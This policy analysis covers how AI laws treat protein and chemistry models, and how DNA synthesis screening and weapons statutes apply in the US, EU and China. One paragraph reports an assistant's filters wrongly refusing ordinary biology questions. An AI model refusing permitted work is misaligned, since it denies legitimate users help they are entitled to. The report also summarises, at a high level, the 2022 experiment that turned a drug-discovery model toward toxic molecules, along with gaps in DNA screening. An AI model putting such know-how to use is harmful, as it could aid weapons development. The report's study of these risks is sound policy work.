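The EU's AI Act covers ESM3 as a model only if it is general-purpose. The Act's definition requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, but gives no figures. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler test. Under paragraph 17, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Paragraph 20 allows exceptions in both directions, so a model that doesn't meet this test still counts if it "exceptionally" displays significant generality and performs many distinct tasks well. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

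Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that an earlier working paper proposed a lower threshold of 10^22 operations. The Commission explains that its example models below 10^23 came from academics and non-profits doing research, so it considered them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. That reasoning suits chatbots better than biology, where universities build most of the publicly documented models. The middle version of ESM3, at 2.47×10^22 operations, would have met the compute part of the originally proposed test.

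Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, argues that the largest ESM3 model already meets the test in paragraph 17 of the EU guidelines. The model exceeds the compute threshold, and it reads and writes chains of amino acids, whose combinations carry meaning much as combinations of words do. Paragraph 17 does not require the language to be human. A footnote in the guidelines slightly supports her argument, since it counts computer code as text.

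However, paragraph 19 explains that the Commission chose language because models can use it "to communicate, store knowledge, and reason", and that no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) takes this to mean human language, which is probably right. Its claim that ESM3 never receives any human language is slightly too strong, because the model accepts and predicts keywords about a protein's function, though this is far from being able to hold a conversation.

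Hopkins's second argument, that ESM3 is general enough for the exception in paragraph 20, is better. The model can invent proteins, predict their shapes, work back from a shape to a sequence and label what a protein does. Recital 98 of the Act suggests that a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data without human labelling, and even the smallest version of ESM3 is large enough. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also accepted that a model can be general within a single type of data "if the modality is flexible enough", although its examples were text, audio, images and video.

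Everything ESM3 does concerns proteins, and the Act doesn't specify whether breadth within one field is enough to make a model general-purpose. The guidelines' examples of models outside the rules include one trained with 10^24 operations to model "weather patterns or physical systems". The developer of a protein model who read this could reasonably conclude that the Act did not apply.

Even if the Commission accepted the argument, it would still have to designate ESM3 individually before the duty to assess weapons risk applied. That duty covers only general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the largest version of ESM3 used about a ninth of the compute at which the law presumes such risk. To designate it, the Commission would have to find that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and it is unclear whether that means the most advanced protein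 models or the most advanced models of any kind.

### Would the proposed remedies work?

Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 and think it should. They judge that the model could ease four of the seven steps in a simplified account of a biological attack. They acknowledge that this judgement is subjective and that no measurements support it. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk.

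Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies. The quickest is for the Commission to interpret "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3 under its existing powers. The Commission could also revise its guidelines, without anyone else's approval, to drop the language condition or to recognise models that do many different tasks within one field. Third, the EU could amend the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. This would be the most robust remedy, but also the slowest. Finally, the EU could use other laws, such as export controls or the proposed Biotech Act. Qureshi and colleagues prefer a combination of the first two.

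However, their plan would miss the downloadable version of ESM3, which Qureshi and colleagues concentrate on because a malicious user could most easily get hold of it. They put its training compute at 1.07×10^24 operations, but according to Hayes and colleagues, that figure is for the largest version. The downloadable one used less than a thirtieth of the 10^23 threshold. Simply dropping the language condition would therefore cover the largest version, which EvolutionaryScale already controls. To cover the one that people can run on their own machines, the Commission would have to use the exception for unusually general models, or legislators would have to change the Act.

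The Commission had apparently not settled the question by the end of July 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes the same compute figure and language condition but does not mention biological models. The Commission's FAQ does not mention them either.

Biology doesn't seem to be a priority in the rest of the Commission's work on the Act either. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal note in which officials prioritised reviewing the compute threshold and listed the criteria for systemic risk as less urgent. The opposite order would be more useful for biological models, because clearer criteria could help the Commission designate one as posing systemic risk, while raising the threshold would leave these models even further below it.

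The AI Office could also settle individual cases in private. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. A developer might learn this way that its model is covered, but other developers might not hear about it.

### ESM3 under American and Chinese rules

President Biden's revoked executive order would have dealt with the largest ESM3 more directly than any rule now in force. It set a lower reporting threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations, which applied whether or not they could produce language. The largest ESM3 used more than ten times that amount. The middle version used about a quarter of it, and the downloadable version, which is the hardest to control, used far less, so the threshold would have missed both.

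ESM3 would need about 93 times as much training compute to reach the threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Even then, its developer could argue that a protein model isn't general-purpose. Most of the duties also apply only to developers with revenue above a set level, which would exclude nearly every university and biotech start-up.

China's filing rules have no compute threshold and cover only services for the public, so a website that let anyone in mainland China design proteins with ESM3 might have to file. But the safety assessment is designed for models that answer questions in words. It has no category for dangerous proteins, and testers would have trouble asking a model that outputs amino acid sequences about discrimination or political content.

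| Rule | Compute threshold | Other main condition | Largest ESM3 (1.07×10^24) | Downloadable ESM3 (at most 2.7×10^21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU, general-purpose model** | 10^23, as a guide | Generates language, or images or video from text | Over the threshold, but probably fails the language condition | Fails both conditions |
| **EU, systemic risk** | 10^25, or individual designation | Must be general-purpose | About a ninth of the threshold | Less than a 3,000th of the threshold |
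| **US order of 2023, revoked** | 10^23 | Trained mainly on biological sequence data | Covered, with a duty to report | Not covered |
| **California, New York and Illinois** | 10^26 | Must be general-purpose | Not covered | Not covered |
| **China, filing rules** | None | Service for the public in mainland China | Possibly covered if someone offers it there | Not covered when a laboratory runs it for itself |

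Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model, used about twice as much compute as the largest ESM3 and would get much the same results. Such models can also design genomes that work. According to the Hindustan Times, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used Evo 2 and its predecessor to design complete genomes, and 16 of the designs produced viruses that infected and killed bacteria.

### The 2022 toxic molecule experiment

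Chemical models can be smaller still. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, a 2022 paper by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, describes an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company. The company's model proposes new drug molecules and normally penalises those likely to be toxic. For a conference on the security implications of new science, the team made it favour toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours on the company's own server, it produced about 40,000 molecules that met the team's score threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, and many others were new.

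None of the rules in the table would clearly cover a model like that one. It doesn't generate language, so it doesn't meet the EU's test. The lower threshold in Biden's order applied only to models of biological sequences, so the developer of a small-molecule model would have had to report it to the government only if its training reached 10^26 operations.

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. A chatbot needs a great deal of both because its users may ask about anything. A drug-discovery model needs to learn only how a molecule's structure relates to its effects, which it can do from far fewer examples. Epoch AI concludes that progress in biological AI depends more on the availability and quality of data than on compute, and suspects that compute matters even less for the capabilities most open to misuse.

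Many developers also start from someone else's model and train it a little further on data for a particular task, which takes a tiny fraction of the original compute. In the EU they would rarely count as providers, even if the model were clearly general-purpose, because the Commission normally counts them only if the further training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

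The toxicity scores for the 40,000 candidates were predictions, which may be wrong, and the team did not make any of the molecules. Some might be too hard to produce or too unstable to use. The fluorescent protein shows how far a design can be from a working product, even for experts with a good laboratory. Hayes and colleagues computed tens of thousands of candidates and chose 88 to make in the first round. The most original of those that worked was 50 times dimmer than natural fluorescent proteins, and they needed a second round to get a bright one. The 2022 experiment is good evidence that a small model can suggest dangerous molecules quickly, but it doesn't show how much closer that would bring an attacker to a weapon.

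### Who makes these models?

Epoch AI's database of biology AI models, funded by Sentinel Bio, lists 1,196 released since September 2024, including some leading chatbots. Nearly half of the models are for designing or analysing proteins or for designing small molecules, mostly for use as drugs. The few that report their training compute used between 10^17 and 10^24 operations, so even the largest of these is well below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

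Developers in the United States and China made most of the models. Britain, Canada, Germany and Switzerland follow a long way behind, and of these only Germany is in the EU. Among the models for which Epoch AI knew the organisations involved, 29% came from partners in more than one country. An EU rule could still reach foreign developers, because offering a model for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market, but most of the developers it affected would be outside the EU.

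Universities produced the great majority of the models, although companies produced a much larger share of the 72 that Epoch AI considers notable. Only 3.2% of all the models have any documented safeguards, and 2.5% have a documented risk assessment. In the database, 95% of the leading language models have safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the specialised biological models. These figures are imperfect because software extracted most of the data from published papers, and developers may take precautions that they don't write up. Many of the models have no obvious use in a weapon, so a missing risk assessment is not always a failing.

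### Alternatives to compute

The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do and says it will keep looking for other criteria that small developers could apply easily. One alternative is to test a model's capabilities directly. A test could identify a small but dangerous chemistry model and exempt a large, harmless one that studies plants. But only 2.3% of the models in Epoch AI's database report any evaluation of dangerous capabilities, and most university groups have neither the expertise nor the money to run one. Tests run on a computer would also leave the same doubts as the 40,000 molecules did.

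Testing every model would waste a lot of effort. Regulators could instead list the types of model that need closer scrutiny, such as those that predict how transmissible a virus is, and require tests only for those. This would still burden some useful research on vaccines and outbreaks. The burden would be easier to justify if officials supplied the tests, since academics already have trouble working out how the law applies to them. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that even the distinction between an AI model and an AI system is legally uncertain.

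Another approach is to restrict the training data, which makes sense if data matters more than compute. Some developers already do this voluntarily. EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* says that the company removed data on viruses from the downloadable version, along with some proteins from organisms on an American list of dangerous agents. A committee of technical experts then reviewed the model and found that the benefits of releasing it greatly outweighed the risks. Evo 2's developers also left out data on certain viruses.

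Epoch AI points out that someone who has a model's parameters can get around this approach by training the model further on the missing data. Excluding data would also seriously hold back research in some fields. At least 38 models in the database were trained on GISAID, a collection of influenza and coronavirus sequences, and a ban on such data would hinder scientists who study potential pandemics. Restricting a small amount of especially sensitive data would do less damage than a general rule against training on viral data.

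Managed access leaves the model intact but limits who can use it. The developer keeps the parameters on its own servers, checks users' identities and can revoke their access. EvolutionaryScale does something like this with its larger models. Google DeepMind plans to offer trusted access to its specialised science models through Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, according to the Hindustan Times. Of the three alternatives, managed access gives the most control over a model already known to be dangerous.

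It also conflicts most directly with open science. Only 3.8% of the models in Epoch AI's database are available solely through a developer's servers, while 23% have parameters that anyone can download. Researchers rely on that openness. About one in five of the models is adapted from an earlier one, and 58 of them build on ESM-2, the predecessor of ESM3. If ESM-2's developers had kept the parameters private, many of those projects would have needed special permission or might never have started.

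Access controls can also shut out honest users. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its filters blocked many ordinary biology questions. In August 2026 the company released an update that cut these mistaken refusals by about 85%. A large company can afford to fix such errors and vet its customers, but a university group usually can't. If a government wanted a university group to keep a risky model behind a login, the government would probably have to pay for the servers and the vetting.

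## Who has to screen orders for synthetic DNA?

Most AI rules don't cover specialised biology models, but anything these models design is only a computer file until someone makes it. A rule on DNA orders works the same way whether the design came from a chatbot, a small protein model or a textbook.

In the United States, federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders. Private buyers have no such duty. The White House issued the policy in November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027. The European Commission has proposed a law that would require every seller in the EU to screen orders. China appears to have no national requirement.

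### From a file to a molecule

Biologists worried about DNA orders long before they worried about AI. In 2002 scientists in New York State announced that they had built a working poliovirus from its published genetic sequence and DNA they had bought, without starting from a live virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) notes that the result did not surprise virologists, who had known the underlying method for two decades, but that it changed the policy debate. Four years later a reporter for *The Guardian* invented a company and had a short fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London, after taking scientific advice on how to keep the fragment harmless. Many suppliers at the time checked orders only sometimes or not at all.

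Regulators find synthesis attractive to regulate because a DNA company can refuse an order, but screening orders has limits even when it works. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch, and an attacker might also get a pathogen from nature or from a laboratory. Screening also does nothing about chemical weapons, except for toxins that an organism can produce from a gene.

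### How a supplier checks an order

The supplier first uses software to compare the ordered sequence with databases of regulated pathogens and toxins. The software compares both the DNA and the proteins it encodes, since different stretches of DNA can encode the same protein. In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which is still the main industry group, and agreed on a common screening procedure. Under this procedure, a human expert reviews each match and accepts the order, rejects it or asks for more information about the customer.

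A match alone does not show that the buyer means harm, because a group working on a vaccine may have good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. The supplier therefore checks the customer too. It asks for an institution, an address and contact details, and compares the name with government lists of people and organisations it may not supply. If the sequence is of concern, the supplier also has to find out whether the buyer works in a real laboratory and what the DNA is for. Since 2010, American guidance has advised suppliers to contact the FBI if they cannot resolve their doubts.

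Expert review is expensive, and falling DNA prices leave less money to pay for it. In July 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed automatically comparing orders with a fixed list, without expert review. Critics considered this less thorough than what many companies already did, and the two companies had dropped the idea by September. Suppliers still have a financial reason to screen less. Gammack, who works at a company that sells synthetic DNA, writes in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening delays orders and sometimes means turning away revenue, which may then go to a supplier that doesn't screen.

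AI makes the sequence check harder. Comparing an order with a database works when a threat resembles something already known, but researchers have shown that machine learning can redesign a protein to keep its function without looking much like the original. Major suppliers updated their software in response. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that later tests of the updated tools still found uneven results.

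A better check would judge a sequence by what it does. In 2010 the National Academies concluded that nobody could yet predict from a genetic sequence whether an organism would cause disease. NIST, the federal standards institute, has since spent several years developing benchmarks for what screening tools can detect, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes the results as encouraging. Until function-based screening matures, the customer check matters more because it doesn't depend on recognising the design.

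### How many suppliers screen?

Only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify, according to a map of the industry cited by Zakaria and colleagues. The map comes from IBBIS, a non-profit in Geneva that offers free screening software. This figure seems to contradict ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which states that companies with roughly 80% of the world's synthesis capacity screen voluntarily.

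Both can be true, because a few large companies make most of the DNA and they are the ones that screen. More suppliers probably screen than the 69 counted, since some may do so without publishing anything. But the number of suppliers matters more for security than their capacity, because a malicious customer needs only one that doesn't screen orders.

Suppliers that promise to screen orders don't always check them well. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which researchers placed orders in the name of an invented organisation with no laboratory. Almost all the suppliers tested, including nearly all the consortium members in the test, shipped material that a careful check should have stopped. Screening is difficult partly because each supplier sees only its own orders.

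Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Public evidence suggests the industry is far from both goals.

### The American route to a buying rule

The first American screening guidance came out in 2010 and was voluntary, even for researchers with federal grants. A 2015 study by the J. Craig Venter Institute found that most suppliers followed it anyway. The study also suggested that a rule on where federally funded scientists could buy DNA would give the remaining suppliers a strong reason to comply, because those scientists bought so much of the DNA sold in the country.

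The White House science office adopted that idea in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (OSTP, 2024), issued under President Biden's AI order. From 26 April 2025, federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that declared they followed the framework (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2025)). Suppliers vouched for their own compliance. They could also choose their own screening software, although they were supposed to apply NIST standards where these existed (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's advice to suppliers, 2025).

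Under the framework, suppliers would at first look for sequences of concern at least 200 nucleotides (letters of the genetic code) long. From October 2026 the minimum would fall to 50, and suppliers would also have to look for sequences that make an organism more toxic or infectious, even if the organism was not on a control list.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, nine days after the buying rule was due to start. The order, which also deals with dangerous research, gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* notes that the order was also meant to extend screening to research without federal money, an estimated 25% of American work on human pathogens.

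The 90 days passed without a new framework, which left researchers without a settled rule for a year and a half. Epstein and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the order had cancelled the funding requirement and left the future of screening uncertain. In a notice on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the government agency ASPR promised an update once a replacement was available.

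### What the 2026 policy requires

The replacement is the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), which the White House issued on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that has campaigned for screening for years, describes how the policy works in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

NIST maintains the list of sequences of concern, writes the standards and verifies the screening tools. To be certified, a supplier must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a verified tool, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers.

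Epstein and colleagues trace the eight-year period for keeping records to the time limit for prosecuting someone who possesses a biological agent without a peaceful reason. A supplier should therefore still have its records for as long as a prosecutor could use them.

Benchtop synthesizers must also come from certified suppliers. They may run only jobs that a verified screening tool has authorised, and can work offline only to a limited extent, under conditions that NIST has checked. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines, but the control over each job is new. This control matters because no supplier checks the sequence when a laboratory makes its own DNA.

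The other large change is that NIST is to test both suppliers and screening tools by trying to get dangerous orders past them. Under the old framework, a company could declare that it complied without being checked, so buyers could not tell good screening from bad. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of coverage in the journal *Science*, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

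The penalties fall mainly on the buyer. A recipient that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also makes compliance a factor in payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. A university that could lose all its grants over one careless order has a strong reason to control purchasing centrally. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects this to create a great deal of extra work for biosafety staff.

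### What it leaves out

The policy binds only people who accept federal research money. Suppose that in November 2027 three American customers want the same sequence of concern. A university group with a federal grant has to order from a certified supplier, but a start-up funded by investors can order from anyone, and so can a hobbyist. If either chooses a certified supplier, the order will probably go through the same checks, but NTI points out that nothing requires a supplier to screen its private customers. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to seek certification.

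The policy says officials should apply it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI found no mechanism for doing so. Executive Order 14292 called for more, but the administration seems to have gone about as far as it can through grant conditions.

Another gap, as Gronvall notes, is that the policy applies only to new benchtop synthesizers, not to those already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines, but doesn't require them to. Esvelt also criticises the 50-nucleotide minimum and says some key wording is vague.

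The policy might not last, either, because a future president can revise it as easily as Trump replaced Biden's version. NIST's duties are also "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubts that the money will arrive in time for NIST to finish its work in the 340 days over which the policy takes effect. If NIST verified the tools late, suppliers could not become certified on time, and the government would have to delay the buying rule or leave researchers with few suppliers to buy from.

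### Bills in Congress and the states

Two bipartisan bills would close the gap for private buyers, but both were still pending in mid-November 2026. Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the Senate bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), in January. It would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen orders and customers. The requirement would apply to every supplier that sells to American customers, with audits and tests by people posing as attackers (AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*). The bill would also set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools and require a review of all the government's existing powers over biosecurity (Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*).

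The House bill, H.R. 10197, is apparently the one from Republican August Pfluger and Democrat Chrissy Houlahan that ChinaTalk describes as narrower. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in 2027, after the new Congress meets. Bills that have not passed before the new Congress meets will lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. NTI also wants to extend the screening duty to resellers and exports, give Commerce one year to write binding rules, and have NIST test the screening tools against AI-designed sequences.

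Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces an open letter from June in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists, security experts and American DNA manufacturers in asking for a law. Supporting it is easy for the AI companies, since another industry would do the work. The manufacturers' support is more telling, but large suppliers also stand to benefit, because they already pay for screening and a law would impose the same cost on smaller competitors that undercut them. Mehta and Hopkins warn that such a law could entrench the big companies, and suggest public NIST standards and a competitive market in screening services to guard against this.

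At the state level, California has had a law since 2022 on how its public universities buy synthetic DNA. It doesn't expressly cover the makers of benchtop machines, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies*. Legislators in California and New York have introduced bills that would require screening more widely. A state law could bind private buyers and sellers within the state, but customers could still order DNA by post from a supplier in another state.

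### The EU's proposal to bind sellers

No EU law in force appears to require suppliers to screen orders. On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a screening requirement as part of the European Biotech Act, a regulation that Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt in 2027. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on an accompanying directive in June 2026, but the screening duties are in the regulation.

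The biosecurity part of the regulation covers "biotechnology products of concern". It would apply to every business that sells or makes synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU, regardless of who the customer is or who funds the research. Sellers would have to screen orders, check customers and report suspicious transactions, and benchtop synthesizers would need built-in screening. The regulation would bind suppliers directly, whereas the American policy affects them only through customers who want to keep their grants.

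Member states would enforce the rules through audits focused on the riskiest suppliers. The maximum fine would be 5% of a company's annual global revenue, which for very large companies is more than the 3% they risk under the AI Act for failing to assess a dangerous model. The quality of enforcement could vary between countries, and a small member state may have few officials who can judge whether screening software works. NSTM-6 gives this job to a single technical agency.

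The proposal would also set up an advisory group whose remit includes AI models. The group could point out protein or DNA models that the AI Act doesn't clearly cover. Its advice alone would not oblige a developer to test a model or keep it private, but it could give the Commission a reason to revise its guidelines.

Whether screening is worth the money depends on how often it would prevent a disaster. Zakaria and colleagues cite cost-benefit studies of Britain and the EU which found that screening can pay for itself even after allowing for the concerns of suppliers and researchers. They say inaction would cost substantially more than putting screening in place. ChinaTalk gives a figure for Britain of £3.50 in avoided losses for every £1 spent, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank.

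The costs in such a calculation are fairly easy to estimate, since they consist of software, staff time and delayed orders. The benefits are harder to estimate because they come mostly from the small chance of avoiding an enormous loss, and there is no record of past attacks to estimate that chance from. The ratio of benefits to costs is therefore weak evidence for a precise level of spending, but it does suggest that screening is cheap enough to be worthwhile even if it rarely stops anyone.

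### Voluntary screening in China

ChinaTalk reports that China has no mandatory national system for screening orders, and Mehta and Hopkins describe it as the largest market without national guidance on screening. Both are general accounts in English that do not review China's regulations and technical standards one by one, so they could have missed a narrower requirement. ChinaTalk also suggests that a few sections of China's Biosecurity Law could plausibly support a screening duty. If so, regulators might be able to introduce one without new legislation.

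About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, and some of the largest already screen orders. GenScript, which has close links to China, was one of the five founders of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. BGI, a large Chinese genomics company, joined in 2017, and Tsingke Biotech is also a member. The consortium's rules allow members to supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to genuine laboratories doing legitimate research. A supplier that breaks these rules could lose its membership and damage its reputation, but it apparently faces no penalty under Chinese law.

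ChinaTalk argues that China has more to gain from screening than the United States does. Chinese developers release many open-weight models, so screening DNA orders would catch some misuse of the models that wasn't prevented earlier. Screening may also be easier to run in China, because the state already verifies most people's identities. But a Chinese supplier, like any other, would still need to ask about the customer's laboratory and project, because a verified identity doesn't show that someone has a good reason to order part of a virus.

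| | United States (NSTM-6) | European Union (proposed Biotech Act) | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status in late 2026** | Issued, with full effect from October 2027 | Proposed, with adoption expected in 2027 | No national requirement, according to ChinaTalk |
| **Who has the duty** | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding, who must buy from certified suppliers | Every business that sells or manufactures synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Nobody by law, but consortium members screen voluntarily |
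| **Private buyers** | Not covered | Covered through the seller | Covered only if the supplier chooses to screen |
| **Who checks the screening** | NIST tests tools and suppliers | Member states audit suppliers | No public authority |
| **Benchtop machines** | New machines must refuse unauthorised jobs | Machines must have built-in screening | No known rule |
| **Maximum penalty** | Loss of funding and up to five years' exclusion | 5% of annual global revenue | None known |

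### Can American buyers spread screening abroad?

Mehta and Hopkins argue that the United States can raise standards worldwide without a treaty. By their figures, which come from a market-research firm, American customers buy about 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Any supplier that wants those customers, wherever it is based, has to meet American rules, and many would find it simpler to screen everyone. They think American requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders.

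They also expect the effect to reinforce itself, because a supplier would rather earn one certificate that several countries accept than satisfy each government separately. An international technical standard for screening, ISO 20688-2, has existed since 2024. If American rules were based on it, other countries could recognise the same certificate in trade agreements.

The argument is sound for a law that covers the whole American market, such as S. 3741, but weaker for current US policy. The 30% to 40% includes purchases by drug companies, which are among the biggest buyers and often use their own money. NSTM-6 gives suppliers no reason to screen those orders, and a foreign supplier could keep one procedure for customers with federal grants and a looser one for everyone else.

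The suppliers most likely to respond already screen orders. A large exporter in Shenzhen or Berlin wants American university customers and probably belongs to the consortium. NSTM-6 could still improve its screening, because the exporter would have to use tools that NIST has tested, and the red-team results show how much room there is to improve. But a small company that sells only to local laboratories gains nothing from American certification. IBBIS interviews across 15 African countries found that researchers' suppliers did little or no screening, largely because few of those countries had clear regulations.

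Competition may even discourage screening. Zakaria and colleagues describe a free-rider problem in which suppliers that skip the checks can offer lower prices and faster delivery, and attract customers whose orders would draw questions elsewhere. A stricter rule in one country makes those suppliers more attractive to buyers who want to avoid scrutiny. Free software from IBBIS and from SecureDNA, a Swiss organisation, reduces the cost of screening, but someone still has to review the matches and telephone the customers. Zakaria and colleagues include staff of both organisations, so they have an interest in wider screening, but their free-rider argument doesn't depend on which software suppliers use.

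Political tension between the United States and China could also weaken the incentive. Mehta and Hopkins note that mistrust makes it harder to share information about suspicious customers, and that the discovery of an illegal laboratory run by Chinese nationals near Las Vegas led to calls for tighter measures, especially for Chinese suppliers. If the United States barred those suppliers from federally funded research, they would lose a commercial reason to meet US standards.

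ChinaTalk proposes adding screening to the agenda of the AI talks between the United States and China. Unlike an arms-control agreement, a screening rule protects the country that adopts it even if the other side does nothing, so neither government would have to wait for the other. A Chinese screening requirement would also cover Chinese suppliers that have no American customers, which NSTM-6 cannot do.

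## What do existing laws on weapons, pathogens and toxic chemicals cover?

Screening by DNA suppliers is fairly new, but governments have much older laws that prohibit chemical and biological weapons and regulate the laboratories and factories that could make them. Hardly any of these laws mention AI. The criminal offences apply however a weapon was designed, but many of the laboratory and chemical rules depend on lists of pathogens and chemicals, which won't include a newly designed virus or poison.

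### Weapons offences

The main American offence on biological weapons, in the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013), carries up to life in prison for knowingly developing, making, acquiring or possessing a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* adds a lesser offence, with a maximum of 10 years, for possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. Prosecutors can use it without proving that the defendant planned an attack.

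Smallpox has its own offence, which applies regardless of purpose. Anyone who knowingly makes, synthesises or possesses the virus without the health secretary's authority faces at least 25 years in prison. The offence also covers derivatives that contain more than 85% of the virus's gene sequence, so this is one of the few criminal laws that define a weapon partly by its sequence. The general offence would still apply to anyone who made a more distantly related virus as a weapon.

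The chemical offence, in the U.S. Code's *Prohibited activities*, covers anyone who knowingly develops, makes, owns or uses a chemical weapon, and anyone who knowingly helps "in any way". *18 U.S.C. § 229F (Definitions)* copies the convention's purpose-based test, so the offence can cover a new molecule proposed by an AI model. The Supreme Court narrowed the offence for minor cases in *Bond v. United States* (2014). It overturned the conviction of a woman who had put toxic chemicals where her husband's lover would touch them, because it doubted that Congress had meant to turn a local assault into a chemical weapons case.

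Criminal law in the EU belongs mainly to the member states, but *Directive (EU) 2017/541 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) sets minimum rules on terrorism offences. States must criminalise making, possessing or using chemical or biological weapons, or doing research to develop them, when the aim is terrorist, such as seriously intimidating a population. The directive also covers receiving training for terrorism, and under its recitals this includes teaching oneself from the internet. Someone who asked a chatbot for lessons in order to carry out an attack could therefore be guilty before handling any material.

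The directive does not cover someone who poisons people over a private grudge, so national weapons laws have to deal with that case. Ireland, for example, has a Chemical Weapons Act from 1997 and a Biological Weapons Act from 2011. Dáil Éireann's *Criminal Justice (Terrorist Offences) (Amendment) Bill 2025* (2025), which has a section on training for terrorism, refers to both Acts.

China's Criminal Law deals with these weapons mainly as threats to public security. Articles 114 and 115 punish people who release poisonous substances or infectious pathogens, with penalties up to death if the release kills or seriously injures anyone. Article 125 covers illegally making, trading, transporting or storing such substances where this endangers the public. Preparing dangerous materials for a terrorist act is a separate offence. These provisions describe substances in general terms, so they can apply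 to new ones.

AI changes little about what these offences cover. It may make some of them easier to prove, because a person who plans an attack with a commercial chatbot can leave a written record of their intent with the company. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no such record with a company.

### Why the offences rarely reach developers

Criminal law generally requires a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for lawyers, explains that a person who commits a crime must usually have acted knowingly, while someone who helps must typically have intended the crime to succeed, which is a higher standard. That intention is very hard to show for a chatbot's developer, which provides the same service to millions of people, nearly all of whom have lawful purposes.

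Two American cases illustrate the difference. Prosecutors convicted executives of Backpage, a classified-advertising site, with evidence that staff had edited prostitution advertisements and coached advertisers on how to evade the site's moderators. Prosecutors dropped their case against FedEx, which had allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings but had treated those pharmacies like any other customer. Most AI companies are more like FedEx, though a company that trained or marketed a model for people who want weapons would be closer to Backpage.

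The United States also has an offence of teaching people to make weapons, including chemical and biological ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) traces it to 1995, when someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb online within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing. Congress took years to pass the law, partly because of worries about free speech. It applies to companies as well as individuals and carries up to 20 years in prison. The teacher must either intend the information to be used in a federal crime of violence or know that the particular recipient intends to use it that way. Article 7 of the EU directive, on training others for terrorism, similarly requires a criminal purpose and knowledge of how the trainee will use the skills.

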